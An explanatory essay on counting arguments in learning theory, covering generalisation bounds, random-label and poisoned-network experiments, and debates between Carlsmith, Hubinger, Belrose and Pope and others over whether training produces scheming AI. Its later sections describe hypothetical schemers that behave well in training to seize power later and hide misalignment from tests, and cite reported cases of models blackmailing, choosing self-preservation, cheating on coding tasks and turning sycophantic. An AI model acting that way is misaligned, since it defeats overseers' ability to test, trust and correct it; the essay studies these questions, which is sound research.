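For a single function, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this gives about 300 examples. Doubling N adds about 69 more, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of N. A class of 2^100 functions, far too many to enumerate, requires only about 7,200 examples.

A million 32-bit parameters have 2^32,000,000 settings, though, and even the logarithm of that number is large. The bound therefore requires about 2.2 billion examples, but networks of this size often do well with tens of thousands.

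The theorem is still true. It gives the number of examples that is enough to guarantee success on data from any source, but a learner with fewer examples may also succeed. People who expected large networks to fail treated the lack of a worst-case guarantee as a prediction of failure.

### Random labels and poisoned networks

Perhaps training can reach only a small part of the hypothesis class, which would make the effective N much smaller. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A network with about 1.65 million parameters fit all of them and classified 85.75% of new images correctly, without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

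The researchers then replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". The same network, with the same training settings, again fit all 50,000 images, and training took only a little longer. It classified 9.78% of new images correctly, about what guessing among ten categories would give. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fit 95.2% of the random labels.

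Training can therefore produce functions that only memorise, and it does so when the labels contain no pattern. Any guarantee that depends only on what the network can learn must apply to both experiments, so it cannot ensure good results in either. For the CIFAR-10 network, the classical upper bound on the error rate is about 73,000%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

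A network can fit real labels perfectly and still generalise badly. Huang and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by training networks to read house numbers from street photographs. They poisoned some of the networks by adding a second training goal that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. An ordinary network and a poisoned one both fit the real training data perfectly, but the ordinary one got 97.1% of new images right and the poisoned one 28.2%. In a simpler problem, the researchers found solutions that generalise badly close to every point they checked along the path of ordinary training.

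They also compared a network of 269,722 parameters with a linear model of similar size on CIFAR-10. Both fit the training images perfectly, but the network scored 92% on new images and the linear model 49%. The number of parameters therefore does not determine whether a model generalises.

### Description length in place of a count

The classical derivation treats all N functions alike, but it doesn't have to. Before seeing the data, we can give each function f a weight P(f), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow each function a share δP(f) of the permitted risk. By the same steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

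(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Equal weights of 1/N reproduce the old bound. If we instead choose a code for describing functions and give each function with a b-bit description the weight 2^(−b), the bound depends on the function's description length rather than on N. If we can compress a trained network to 8,000 bits, 50,000 examples guarantee an error rate below about 11%, however many parameters the network had before compression.

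Unlike the count, this bound depends on whether the labels are real or random. Reproducing 50,000 random labels from ten categories generally takes about 166,000 bits. The bound on the error rate is then about 230%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to regions of weight space. If every network in a region does well, and a random draw of weights lands in the region with probability V, then ln(1/V) replaces ln(1/P(f)). A network that tolerates small changes to its weights sits in a larger region, so specifying its weights takes fewer digits.

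Researchers have used compression to obtain informative guarantees for real image classifiers, including some trained on ImageNet. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these guarantees are tight only when the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in a code chosen beforehand. The theorem doesn't explain why real data should have this property, or why training should find those functions.

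### Finding networks by guesswork

According to the volume hypothesis, training finds solutions that generalise mainly because they occupy most of the weight space that fits the training data. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this without gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors. Its "guess and check" method redraws all the weights at random until the network fits every training example.

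Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets. Someone labelling 16 images by coin flip would get them all right about once in 65,536 tries. The researchers used 2 to 32 images from two categories, and networks with more than 10,000 parameters. These networks could fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks found by guess and check did about as well on test images as those trained by gradient descent.

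That comparison unfairly favoured guesswork. Chiang and colleagues explain in slides about the work that they compared networks with similar training losses, and that gradient descent would otherwise do much better. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that the initial weights were so large that gradient descent effectively stopped early. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent scored 83.6% from those initial weights, and guesswork scored 82.8%. With standard initial weights, gradient descent scored 96.3%.

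Guess and check still did far better than the 50% we would expect from a function picked with equal probability from all those that fit. Buzaglo and colleagues help explain this in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). They prove that if a random network computes the target function with probability p, the number of examples guess and check needs depends on the logarithm of 1/p. On average, it tries about 1/p networks before it finds one that computes the target, unless it stops sooner at another that fits, so it is effectively choosing from about 1/p functions. If the target is common among random networks, the total number of possible functions doesn't matter.

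Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 training images in ten categories. Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1, and the smallest had 2^75,958 possible settings. Random guessing would almost never find one that fit the training images, so they used a random walk that avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must be pushed away from each level shows roughly how many networks have that accuracy. Some runs took more than three weeks. The table gives the smallest network's accuracy on new images.

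| Training images | Digits: typical random fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical random fit | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

A function picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data would score about 10%. In most comparisons, gradient descent's advantage shrank as the training set grew. This helps reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with another group's finding that, with more data, typical solutions are often as good as those from gradient descent.

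It is unclear whether the gap closes for networks of practical size. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, by Alexander and colleagues, proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, guess and check gets worse as the model becomes wider and better as it becomes deeper. Peleg and Hein, however, found that depth hurt guess and check on their small image sets.

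### One chance in 10^360,000,000

For larger networks, researchers estimate volume by measuring how far they can move from a trained solution in random directions before the network's behaviour changes too much. In the house-number experiment, Huang and colleagues found that the regions around good solutions had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around bad ones, so the combinatorial explosion favours generalisation here. Small differences in width can produce such ratios. In a space with 270,000 dimensions, a region 10% wider in every direction has about 10^11,000 times the volume.

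Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, improved the method by sampling more often in directions where the weights can change a lot without much effect. They estimated that a random draw of initial weights would have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. Nobody could have produced this model by drawing weights at random, but gradient descent produced it through a long series of small improvements.

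Comparing two networks that both fit the data is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose found that a poisoned image classifier ended training in a smaller region than an ordinary one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But their method tends to underestimate volume by an unknown amount. The Pythia figure is useless as a compression bound because it corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, more than it takes to store 31 million parameters at 32 bits each.

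### Why simple functions take up more space

Suppose 20 bits specify a network, and a simple function requires particular values for only five of them. The other 15 can take any values, so 32,768 settings compute that function. Only one setting computes a function that requires particular values for all 20 bits. Similarly, if the later layers of a real network ignore a unit's output, the weights leading into that unit can take any values without changing the function.

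Defenders of counting arguments say, in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, that a proper count gives more weight to simple functions, because more parameter settings compute them, and so does not predict overfitting. This is a good reply, but it replaces the count of functions with a measure that someone has to justify.

There is good evidence that networks have an inductive bias of this kind. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues report that untrained networks with random weights compute simple functions. They reproduced Chiang's results with a different measure of training error, but could not do so with an architecture designed to lack this bias. Pakman and colleagues also discuss 2025 work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that the probability of a random network computing a function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. When Mingard's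 group changed the networks in a way that weakened this bias, generalisation got worse.

Other researchers attribute more of this generalisation to gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues show that in linear models, gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest weights that fits the training data. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved the results of gradient descent but hardly changed those of randomly guessing the weights, so the architecture alone cannot explain the improvement. The architecture and gradient descent could easily both contribute.

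A preference for simple functions helps only if the right answers are simple too, and in the same sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the explanation is missing a reason to expect this. A function's description length depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of individual functions to generalisation without an assumption about the data. One such assumption is that the world is simple, but that is very broad. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A third is that particular kinds of data, such as photographs, have regularities that suit neural networks.

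The third is the easiest to test, and it suggests the bias has limits. Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that the standard bias is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

### What the no free lunch theorems imply

The no free lunch theorem about optimisation has a counterpart for learning. Across all the functions that fit the 992 addition problems used for training, each of the 19,999 possible answers to a new problem is right equally often. Averaged over these functions, every learning method, including random guessing, is therefore right once in 19,999 times on new problems. A network that learns to add does better than this on addition, and worse on functions that match addition on the training problems but differ elsewhere.

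So no method can learn every function from a sample, and a successful learner must have an inductive bias. But, as with the optimisation theorem, this would be a reason to expect failure only if the task were picked at random, and addition was not picked that way.

The theorems also don't rule out general guarantees. Classical theory can guarantee that, with enough data, a learner will come close to the best function in any sufficiently limited hypothesis class, whatever the source of the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this guarantee holds even for a badly chosen class, although the best function in it may be poor.

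Optimists can misuse the success of neural networks in a similar way. An inductive bias that suits images and addition may not suit a new kind of task, so each kind needs its own evidence.

### When a network learns the wrong rule

These experiments and bounds mostly concern new inputs from the same source as the training data. Like a test record with no failures, they are a much weaker guide when the inputs come from a different source.

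Networks also learn errors in their training data. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fit those too, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

A network can also learn a rule that nobody intended, if that rule fits the training data as well as the intended one. The discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay raised a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues as an example. An AI system learned to play a video game in which it was supposed to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, so it generalised to the wrong goal. A preference for simple functions doesn't prevent this, because the unintended rule may be the simpler one.

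The researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes. An astronomical number of strange strategies would have fit those episodes too, yet the system learned to go for the coin. The remedy depends on developers noticing that the training data fit an unintended rule, because otherwise they won't know which examples to add.

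## Counting possible goals to predict scheming AI

When researchers moved the coin, they could easily see that their game-playing AI had learned to go right instead of seeking coins. A more capable AI might learn the wrong goal and still pass such tests. If it knew that developers were training it, it could scheme by collecting the coin wherever they put it, then pursuing its own goal once it had enough power. Many people who worry about scheming rely on a count of possible goals: almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas only a few goals would make it behave well for other reasons.

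### From possible minds to possible schemers

In a 2008 essay on "mind design space", the set of all possible minds, Yudkowsky used 2^trillion possible minds to warn against generalising about how an AI would think. A later reference page makes the same point with 2^1,000,000 minds and adds that humans occupy a tiny volume of the space because they all have the same basic brain parts.

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote of "unbounded degrees of freedom" in an AI's goals. Gyges considers this better than the earlier arguments, but still a counting argument, because it relies on the size of a space. Gyges also points out that almost none of the minds in Yudkowsky's space could ever exist. A large network with random weights and no training would produce only noise.

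Training rejects systems that perform badly, so a count of all possible minds is a poor guide to what training produces. In a 2022 talk, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a more careful counting argument that compared kinds of models that do well in training. A model like Christ has the right values built in. A model like Martin Luther learns what is right from an outside source, as Luther did from the Bible. A model like Blaise Pascal cares about something else but behaves well because it expects punishment otherwise. Hubinger argued that there is essentially one way to be a Christ and several ways to be a Luther, but a huge number of ways to be a Pascal, because a Pascal can care about anything.

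### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Joe Carlsmith examines this reasoning at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of training over which they add up its reward. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could score highly. A "training saint" wants gold coins in the episode. A model with a slightly wrong goal wants something that nearly always comes with getting the coins. A reward seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer has a goal beyond the episode, such as getting as much hydrogen as possible, and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power later.

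What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument has four steps:

1. To score highly, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can score highly with a very wide range of goals that extend beyond the episode.
3. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step holds only if scheming makes sense as a strategy. For example, a model might be able to protect its goal by scoring highly, so that training changes the goal very little.

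Carlsmith is unsure how to justify the fourth step, which seems to assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring models. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well go to a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know his preference, the ratio of restaurants is relevant, but it is unclear how much weight to give it.

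The count also leaves out how strongly training can select among goals, and a small amount of selection can rule out a huge number of alternatives. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example with 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run might have more than a million steps.

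Those 100 steps would help only if something in training favoured non-schemers. If a schemer collected exactly as many coins as a training saint, the reward alone would not lead gradient descent to favour either one. Carlsmith thinks a schemer may earn less reward, because it has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well and when to defect, and a non-schemer could use that computation to earn reward.

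Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, at least if scheming is a good strategy for pursuing long-term goals. So we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong additional reason to think that training won't select a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't assume that every model is equally likely, but the number of ways to be a schemer still matters. He wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal.

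Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries that scheming may seem likely to him partly because people around him take it seriously. In *Scheming AIs*, his overall estimate is about a 25% chance that a model performs well in training in substantial part to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. This estimate applies to a somewhat better-than-human model that coherently pursues goals, understands its own situation, and has been trained on varied, long, real-world tasks, using human feedback after the initial training on text. Carlsmith thinks the risk is higher for more powerful models.

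### The parallel with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope point out that the same four steps would lead us to expect overfitting, but the networks that learned four-digit addition show that this expectation is wrong. They also construct a hazy version of the argument: there seem to be many ways to overfit, so we should take overfitting seriously. Many researchers did take it seriously, and results from deep learning proved them wrong.

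They blame the principle of indifference, which fails in simpler cases than Bertrand's chords. Someone could use it to give any event a 50% chance by dividing the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't". Dice seem to support the principle only because manufacturers make them land on each face equally often. If we spread probability evenly over every orientation in which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners.

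Carlsmith replied that people still need some way to reason when they know very little. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and there is no other evidence, people are inclined to give each resident roughly the same probability. Critics of indifference need to account for such cases, and Carlsmith asks why their account wouldn't also imply a substantial chance of scheming.

He also extended the restaurant analogy. Suppose we guess that Bob went to a Chinese restaurant because his city has 1,000 of them and only 100 Mexican ones. We then learn that Bob recently went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled us about Bob's leisure, but it might still be a reasonable way to guess where he ate. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the failure of the overfitting prediction doesn't by itself make scheming unlikely. Critics would have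 to identify the bias that prevents overfitting and show that it also works against schemers. He agreed that good evidence of such a bias should outweigh the count.

The analogy probably understates the connection, because overfitting and scheming both concern how a network behaves outside its training data. Alex Turner, who had written two papers that used counting to argue that AI systems tend to seek power, made this point in a 2024 memo. Turner argued that counting functions provides almost no evidence of scheming, and that a better argument would estimate how much of the space of network weights leads to it. Turner doubted that training on text followed by light training on human feedback would produce a schemer, and set aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. But Carlsmith's 25% estimate is about models trained on long real-world tasks, so the two disagree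 less than they seem to.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Counting functions does lead people to predict overfitting, but Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs that compute those functions. If a computer reads its program from a tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, a particular program of n bits has a 2^(−n) chance of appearing, so short programs get most of the probability.

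Suppose a program has to reproduce a set of points that lie on a straight line. A program that computes the line might take 50 bits, and one that memorises the points might take 500. The memorising program can give any answers elsewhere, which is why there seem to be so many ways to memorise, but specifying those answers takes more bits. With 100 extra bits there are 2^100 memorising programs, each 600 bits long and so with a probability of 2^(−600). Their total probability is 2^(−500), the same as that of a single 500-bit program, so the line remains 2^450 times as likely.

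The same method can still favour schemers. Suppose a capable model's goal is set by 40 bits, and only one setting makes it helpful. Every other setting makes it scheme, and therefore score highly. If the bits are random, schemers outnumber helpful models by about a trillion to one. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, described counting and simplicity as two sides of the same argument. "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness" because it leaves the goal to whatever bits come next. That is equivalent to saying that the list of all other goals is longer.

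In his reply, Byrnes explained why scheming might differ from overfitting. A program that memorises has to store its training answers, which makes it long. A schemer can work out the right answers from almost any goal, because giving them serves that goal. But this works only if the model can already plan and deceive. Byrnes accepted that counting makes those abilities unlikely too, but assumed them because the debate concerns powerful AI. He also accepted that deception takes extra computation, which counts against scheming, and that the argument provides negligible evidence about systems that, for other reasons, cannot scheme.

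Belrose objected that weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption, not indifference. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from treating each bit on the tape as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Belrose's more important objection was that we have no clear reason to expect conclusions about this imaginary computer to apply to neural networks. Gyges uses the same weighting against Yudkowsky, whose 2008 essay on possible minds cited AIXI, an idealised reasoner that gives simple hypotheses more weight in this way. Researchers have proved that the no free lunch theorems do not hold under such a weighting.

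In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one participant asked what counting adds once we weight the possibilities by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that it is close to 60%. A defender of the counting argument replied that every probability argument needs some measure, and that misaligned goals dominate under every measure that seems reasonable. This defence doesn't rely on a raw count, but it needs an argument that training weights goals in a similar way to those measures.

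### How much a simpler goal would save

Carlsmith doubts that simplicity gives schemers much of an advantage. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, so even a schemer without the concept of honesty would save only about a millionth of the model's capacity. A schemer needs the concept to know what its developers want, so it saves only the extra capacity a model needs to pursue honesty once it understands the concept.

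That extra capacity could be tiny. If a model has 2^50 concepts that could become goals, it can identify any of them with 50 bits. Even if each bit takes up a whole parameter, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

However, a 50-bit saving can be negligible or decisive, depending on how simplicity affects training. If simpler goals help only by freeing parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, saving 50 out of a trillion should hardly matter. If training resembles a draw from Hubinger's random tape, a program that is 50 bits shorter is 2^50, or about 10^15, times as likely. Carlsmith distinguishes these two effects and finds the argument about freeing parameters more compelling, though he also cites evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions before training begins.

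A strong preference for simple goals would also mean that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training would tend to produce models with that goal, even if developers had rewarded them only for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. Most stories about scheming involve goals with some connection to training, such as obtaining gold things for all time. But if goals that come up in training are easier to learn, the developers' intended goal should be easier to learn too.

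### Whether there is a separate goal to count

The example with a 40-bit setting assumes that a model stores its goal separately from the abilities it uses to pursue it. Belrose and Pope call this assumption "goal realism" and reject it. They argue that an AI learns many habits that apply in different situations, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. If so, spreading probability evenly over goals makes no more sense than spreading it evenly over behaviours, which wrongly predicts overfitting.

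They also argue that developers would have little reason to expect training to produce a separate goal. A system whose goal can be swapped for any other has to keep information and skills that its current task doesn't require. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from reusable parts.

Even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it as a person would. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgery plans and picks the one that a second model rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would find ones that fool the second model, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's administrators. This failure is plausible for the system they describe,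 but the example is less reassuring about a model trained to plan through long tasks, which might come up with much better strategies.

Belrose and Pope compare goal realism to an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought natural selection could not determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. They consider the question empty because snapping at either catches the same flies. Selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But a frog that snaps at every black dot will do badly in a room full of black pellets. People who worry about scheming have a similar change in circumstances in mind, because an AI may never have had a real chance to take power during training. Another participant in the debate cited South Korea, where fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman, as a sign that selected behaviour can fail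 when circumstances change.

Carlsmith objected that goals do explain what people do. Someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will get them there. If an AI plans in this way, it has a goal in the sense that matters for scheming, whether or not its network has a separate part for storing it. He acknowledged that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a looser sense.

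Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument cannot justify such a low figure, because a bad argument for scheming is not evidence against it. They also briefly offer some evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing subtle signs that it could succeed. Carlsmith questioned whether such biases work against schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal before and after it gets its chance. Whether a schemer's behaviour is harder for a network to learn is an empirical question.

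### What would match training

Spreading probability evenly over functions does not match training, because it wrongly predicts overfitting. Favoring shorter programs does better, but training adjusts a network's weights and doesn't sample programs. Turner, Belrose and Hubinger all think it is more relevant to measure over the space of possible weights. Belrose said the measure should be the distribution from which developers draw a network's initial weights, and didn't consider that a counting argument. Hubinger said researchers don't understand the space of weights well enough to make the argument there effectively, and Turner took this as a reason to drop the argument.

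Even a perfect measure of initial weights would leave out the path that gradient descent takes. Carlsmith points out that some arguments for scheming depend on this path and that Belrose and Pope do not address them. For example, a model might acquire a rough goal early, such as wanting gold objects, and only later understand training well enough to protect that goal by behaving well. The variety of goals that could lead to scheming still matters in this case, but the outcome depends on when the model acquires its goal and when it learns about training. In *Summing up Scheming AIs section 5*, Carlsmith still considers the basic argument a serious concern if advanced models pursue goals, understand their situation and can score close to the maximum by scheming. Anyone who accepts those conditions needs a reason to expect training to produce a model that does not scheme.

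### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares revived the dispute. According to a resource page for the book, AI systems will pursue unintended goals "because there are many ways to perform well in training". In the later discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a reviewer answered with the coin experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al.). Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the system seek it. An enormous number of strange strategies would also have fit those episodes, but they were presumably more complicated than seeking the coin.

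A defender of the book's argument replied that, among the simple strategies that fit the training data, the ones with unwanted results still far outnumber the others. The reviewer asked why the same reasoning doesn't also rule out the assistants people already use. Developers trained some of these assistants to follow instructions in English and found that they could follow them in other languages too.

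The coin experiment is good evidence that developers can correct a goal by changing a small part of the training data. It is much weaker evidence about scheming, as Byrnes noted, because the game-playing system was far too simple to scheme. A schemer that understood its training would collect the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin wouldn't reveal its goal and might not change it.

Gyges argues that the book makes the same mistake as creationists who calculate the odds of assembling a protein from scratch. The comparison works well against Yudkowsky's claim about a random utility function. It fits Carlsmith's argument less well, because he counts only models that have done well in training, much as a biologist might count only proteins that work. Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting fits Carlsmith's argument better, since it also concerns networks that fit their training data.

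Gyges also thinks the count explains why Yudkowsky's institute wants to halt the development of frontier AI without specifying what progress would justify restarting it. If the problem is the size of the space, no local discovery could make researchers confident enough to continue. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the count as decisive. But someone could also favour a halt because they think training can produce schemers that current tests would miss, and they could name discoveries that would change their mind.

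In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals, because many possible goals could lead an AI to act nicely and most of them would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that someone could say the same about a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker could have many motives, including a plot to poison everyone, but they argue that without specific evidence we have no reason to believe in the plot.

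The cookie example shows why a list of possible motives isn't enough. But we trust coworkers partly because we know from long experience that people hardly ever poison their colleagues. We have no such experience with AI systems more capable than we are. Barnett and colleagues also argue that gradient descent gives developers finer control than evolution had over humans, because it adjusts every parameter directly, whereas evolution could influence behaviour only through genes. That is a reason to expect training to shape goals closely, although developers still have to reward the right behaviour.

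People who accept the counting argument can still reach moderate conclusions. In a May 2026 discussion, one defender suggested that a superintelligent network with random weights might have about one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly, but that the chance might be perhaps 20% after training on human text and perhaps 50% after further training. These figures were only illustrative, but almost all the disagreement that matters is about how much each stage of training raises the chance.

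The evidence about those steps is mixed. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they consider signs of alien motives. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario Anthropic constructed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and distinctly human. A critic responds that this isn't very comforting, because a superintelligent person with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

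The sycophantic update shows that a change by developers can quickly make a model's behaviour worse. Barnett and colleagues emphasise that developers have also made models much better at following instructions, from GPT-1 to GPT-5, by releasing them, looking for problems and correcting them. We would expect neither kind of change if behaviour were drawn evenly from everything that fits the training data. But if a model behaves better after developers penalise cheating, it may have lost the goal that led it to cheat, or it may have learned when developers are likely to notice.

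## Proofs that an AI's alignment can never be certified

Several writers argue that no amount of research could establish whether a well-behaved model is honest or only careful not to get caught, and some offer proofs. If such a proof worked, longer tests and better tools could not settle the question, because the obstacle would be logical rather than practical.

### Telling the truth until midnight

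Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, compares two functions a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both fit everything anyone could have observed before that date. The date has passed and no model took power, but anyone can write the same function with a later date.

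The argument's premise is that a model can learn a practically infinite number of functions. Testing a model or inspecting its network covers only a tiny part of the situations it might meet, and no safety test has ever put a model in charge of humanity. So infinitely many misaligned functions fit any evidence researchers collect. Arvan, who also makes the argument in a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, concludes that alignment research is a "fool's errand". On this view, society will have to control AI as it controls people, through police, armies and social incentives.

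Some of the numbers are wrong. Arvan says chess has at least 10^111 possible moves, which is closer to estimates of the number of possible games. A player usually has a few dozen moves to choose from. The number of possible prompts is supposedly "uncountably large", a term mathematicians use for sets too big to fit on even an endless list, such as the points on a line. But the number of prompts of limited length is finite. A model that reads up to a million word fragments, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can receive about 10^5,000,000 different prompts. The situations a model might be in don't add to this number, because the model responds only to its input.

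The number of functions is finite too. Arvan puts ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion parameters. If each is stored in 16 bits, the parameters have 2^(28 trillion) possible settings, and each setting determines one function.

Correcting the numbers does not refute the argument, since nobody could try 10^5,000,000 prompts either. But the numbers matter little. If only two functions fit the evidence, one describing an honest AI and the other a treacherous one, researchers would face the same problem as with infinitely many.

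### Grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic version of this problem in the 1950s. Call something "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

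Evidence underdetermines a theory when it leaves open which of several theories is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives as examples Goodman's riddle and Descartes's worry that an evil demon could be causing all our experiences. *The New Riddle of Induction* begins with David Hume's point that the past places no logical restrictions on the future. According to Yablo (2011), in *The Kripkenstein Paradox*, Hume asked why the future should resemble the past at all, and Goodman added the question of why emeralds should go on being green when they could just as well go on being grue.

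Goodman argued that whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words we start with, so the date in "grue" doesn't show that the word is contrived. "Bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before it and bleen otherwise.

In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2003), Norton points out that Goodman's argument needs a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies. In ordinary cases, other facts break that symmetry. Emeralds, for instance, are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium, and we know of nothing that would change how these elements absorb light on a particular date. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), Norton blames the general belief in underdetermination on an "impoverished account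 of induction". Two theories can both fit the evidence without being equally well supported by it.

Without some distinction of this kind, Arvan's argument would rule out all induction. A bridge's 50-year record of carrying traffic fits both the rule "carries traffic" and the rule "carries traffic until next Tuesday, then collapses". The training problems for four-digit addition also fit countless wrong rules, yet networks learned to add, apparently because they tend to learn simple functions. Even the proposal to rely on police needs induction, because all our evidence that police deter crime comes from the past and so also fits the rule that they deter crime only until next Tuesday.

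### A system that can hide

Arvan also has a better argument, based on strategy. Language models can reason strategically, can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, and have deceived people. A model with misaligned goals would often do best to hide them, whereas an emerald's colour doesn't depend on whether anyone is examining it.

A test can help distinguish honest models from scheming ones only if the two would behave differently in it. If a scheming model has an independent 1% chance of failing each test, it has only about a 0.7% chance of passing 500 in a row, so 500 clean results would be strong evidence of honesty.

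The argument therefore depends on how well models can hide misalignment and how likely training is to produce it. The number of possible functions doesn't answer either question. The Scientific American article's own examples are of models that hid nothing. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot threatened to kill an Australian philosophy professor, and Google's Gemini told a user to die. A more capable model might hide misalignment much better, which would make clean test results much less reassuring.

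Arvan applies the same argument to evidence from inside the network, but it is weaker there. A model that lies once it has power must be able to recognise that it has power, and its weights must encode this ability even if no test triggers it. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, argue that researchers can uncover deceptive reasoning by tracing and altering a network's internal computations. Finding such a mechanism in a large model may be extremely difficult, but the grue problem does not show that it is impossible.

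### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe AI systems are too rare to find and too hard to check. It begins with a supposed paradox. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules for good behaviour, yet making a system safe would require examples that only such a list could provide.

By the same reasoning, no network could learn to recognise frogs. Nobody can list the rules that distinguish frogs from everything else, but people can label photographs of frogs without a list, and networks learn from the labels. Yao adds that a one-in-a-million disaster appears only about once in a million real examples. Developers can stage rare situations, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin, but not a disaster that nobody has thought of.

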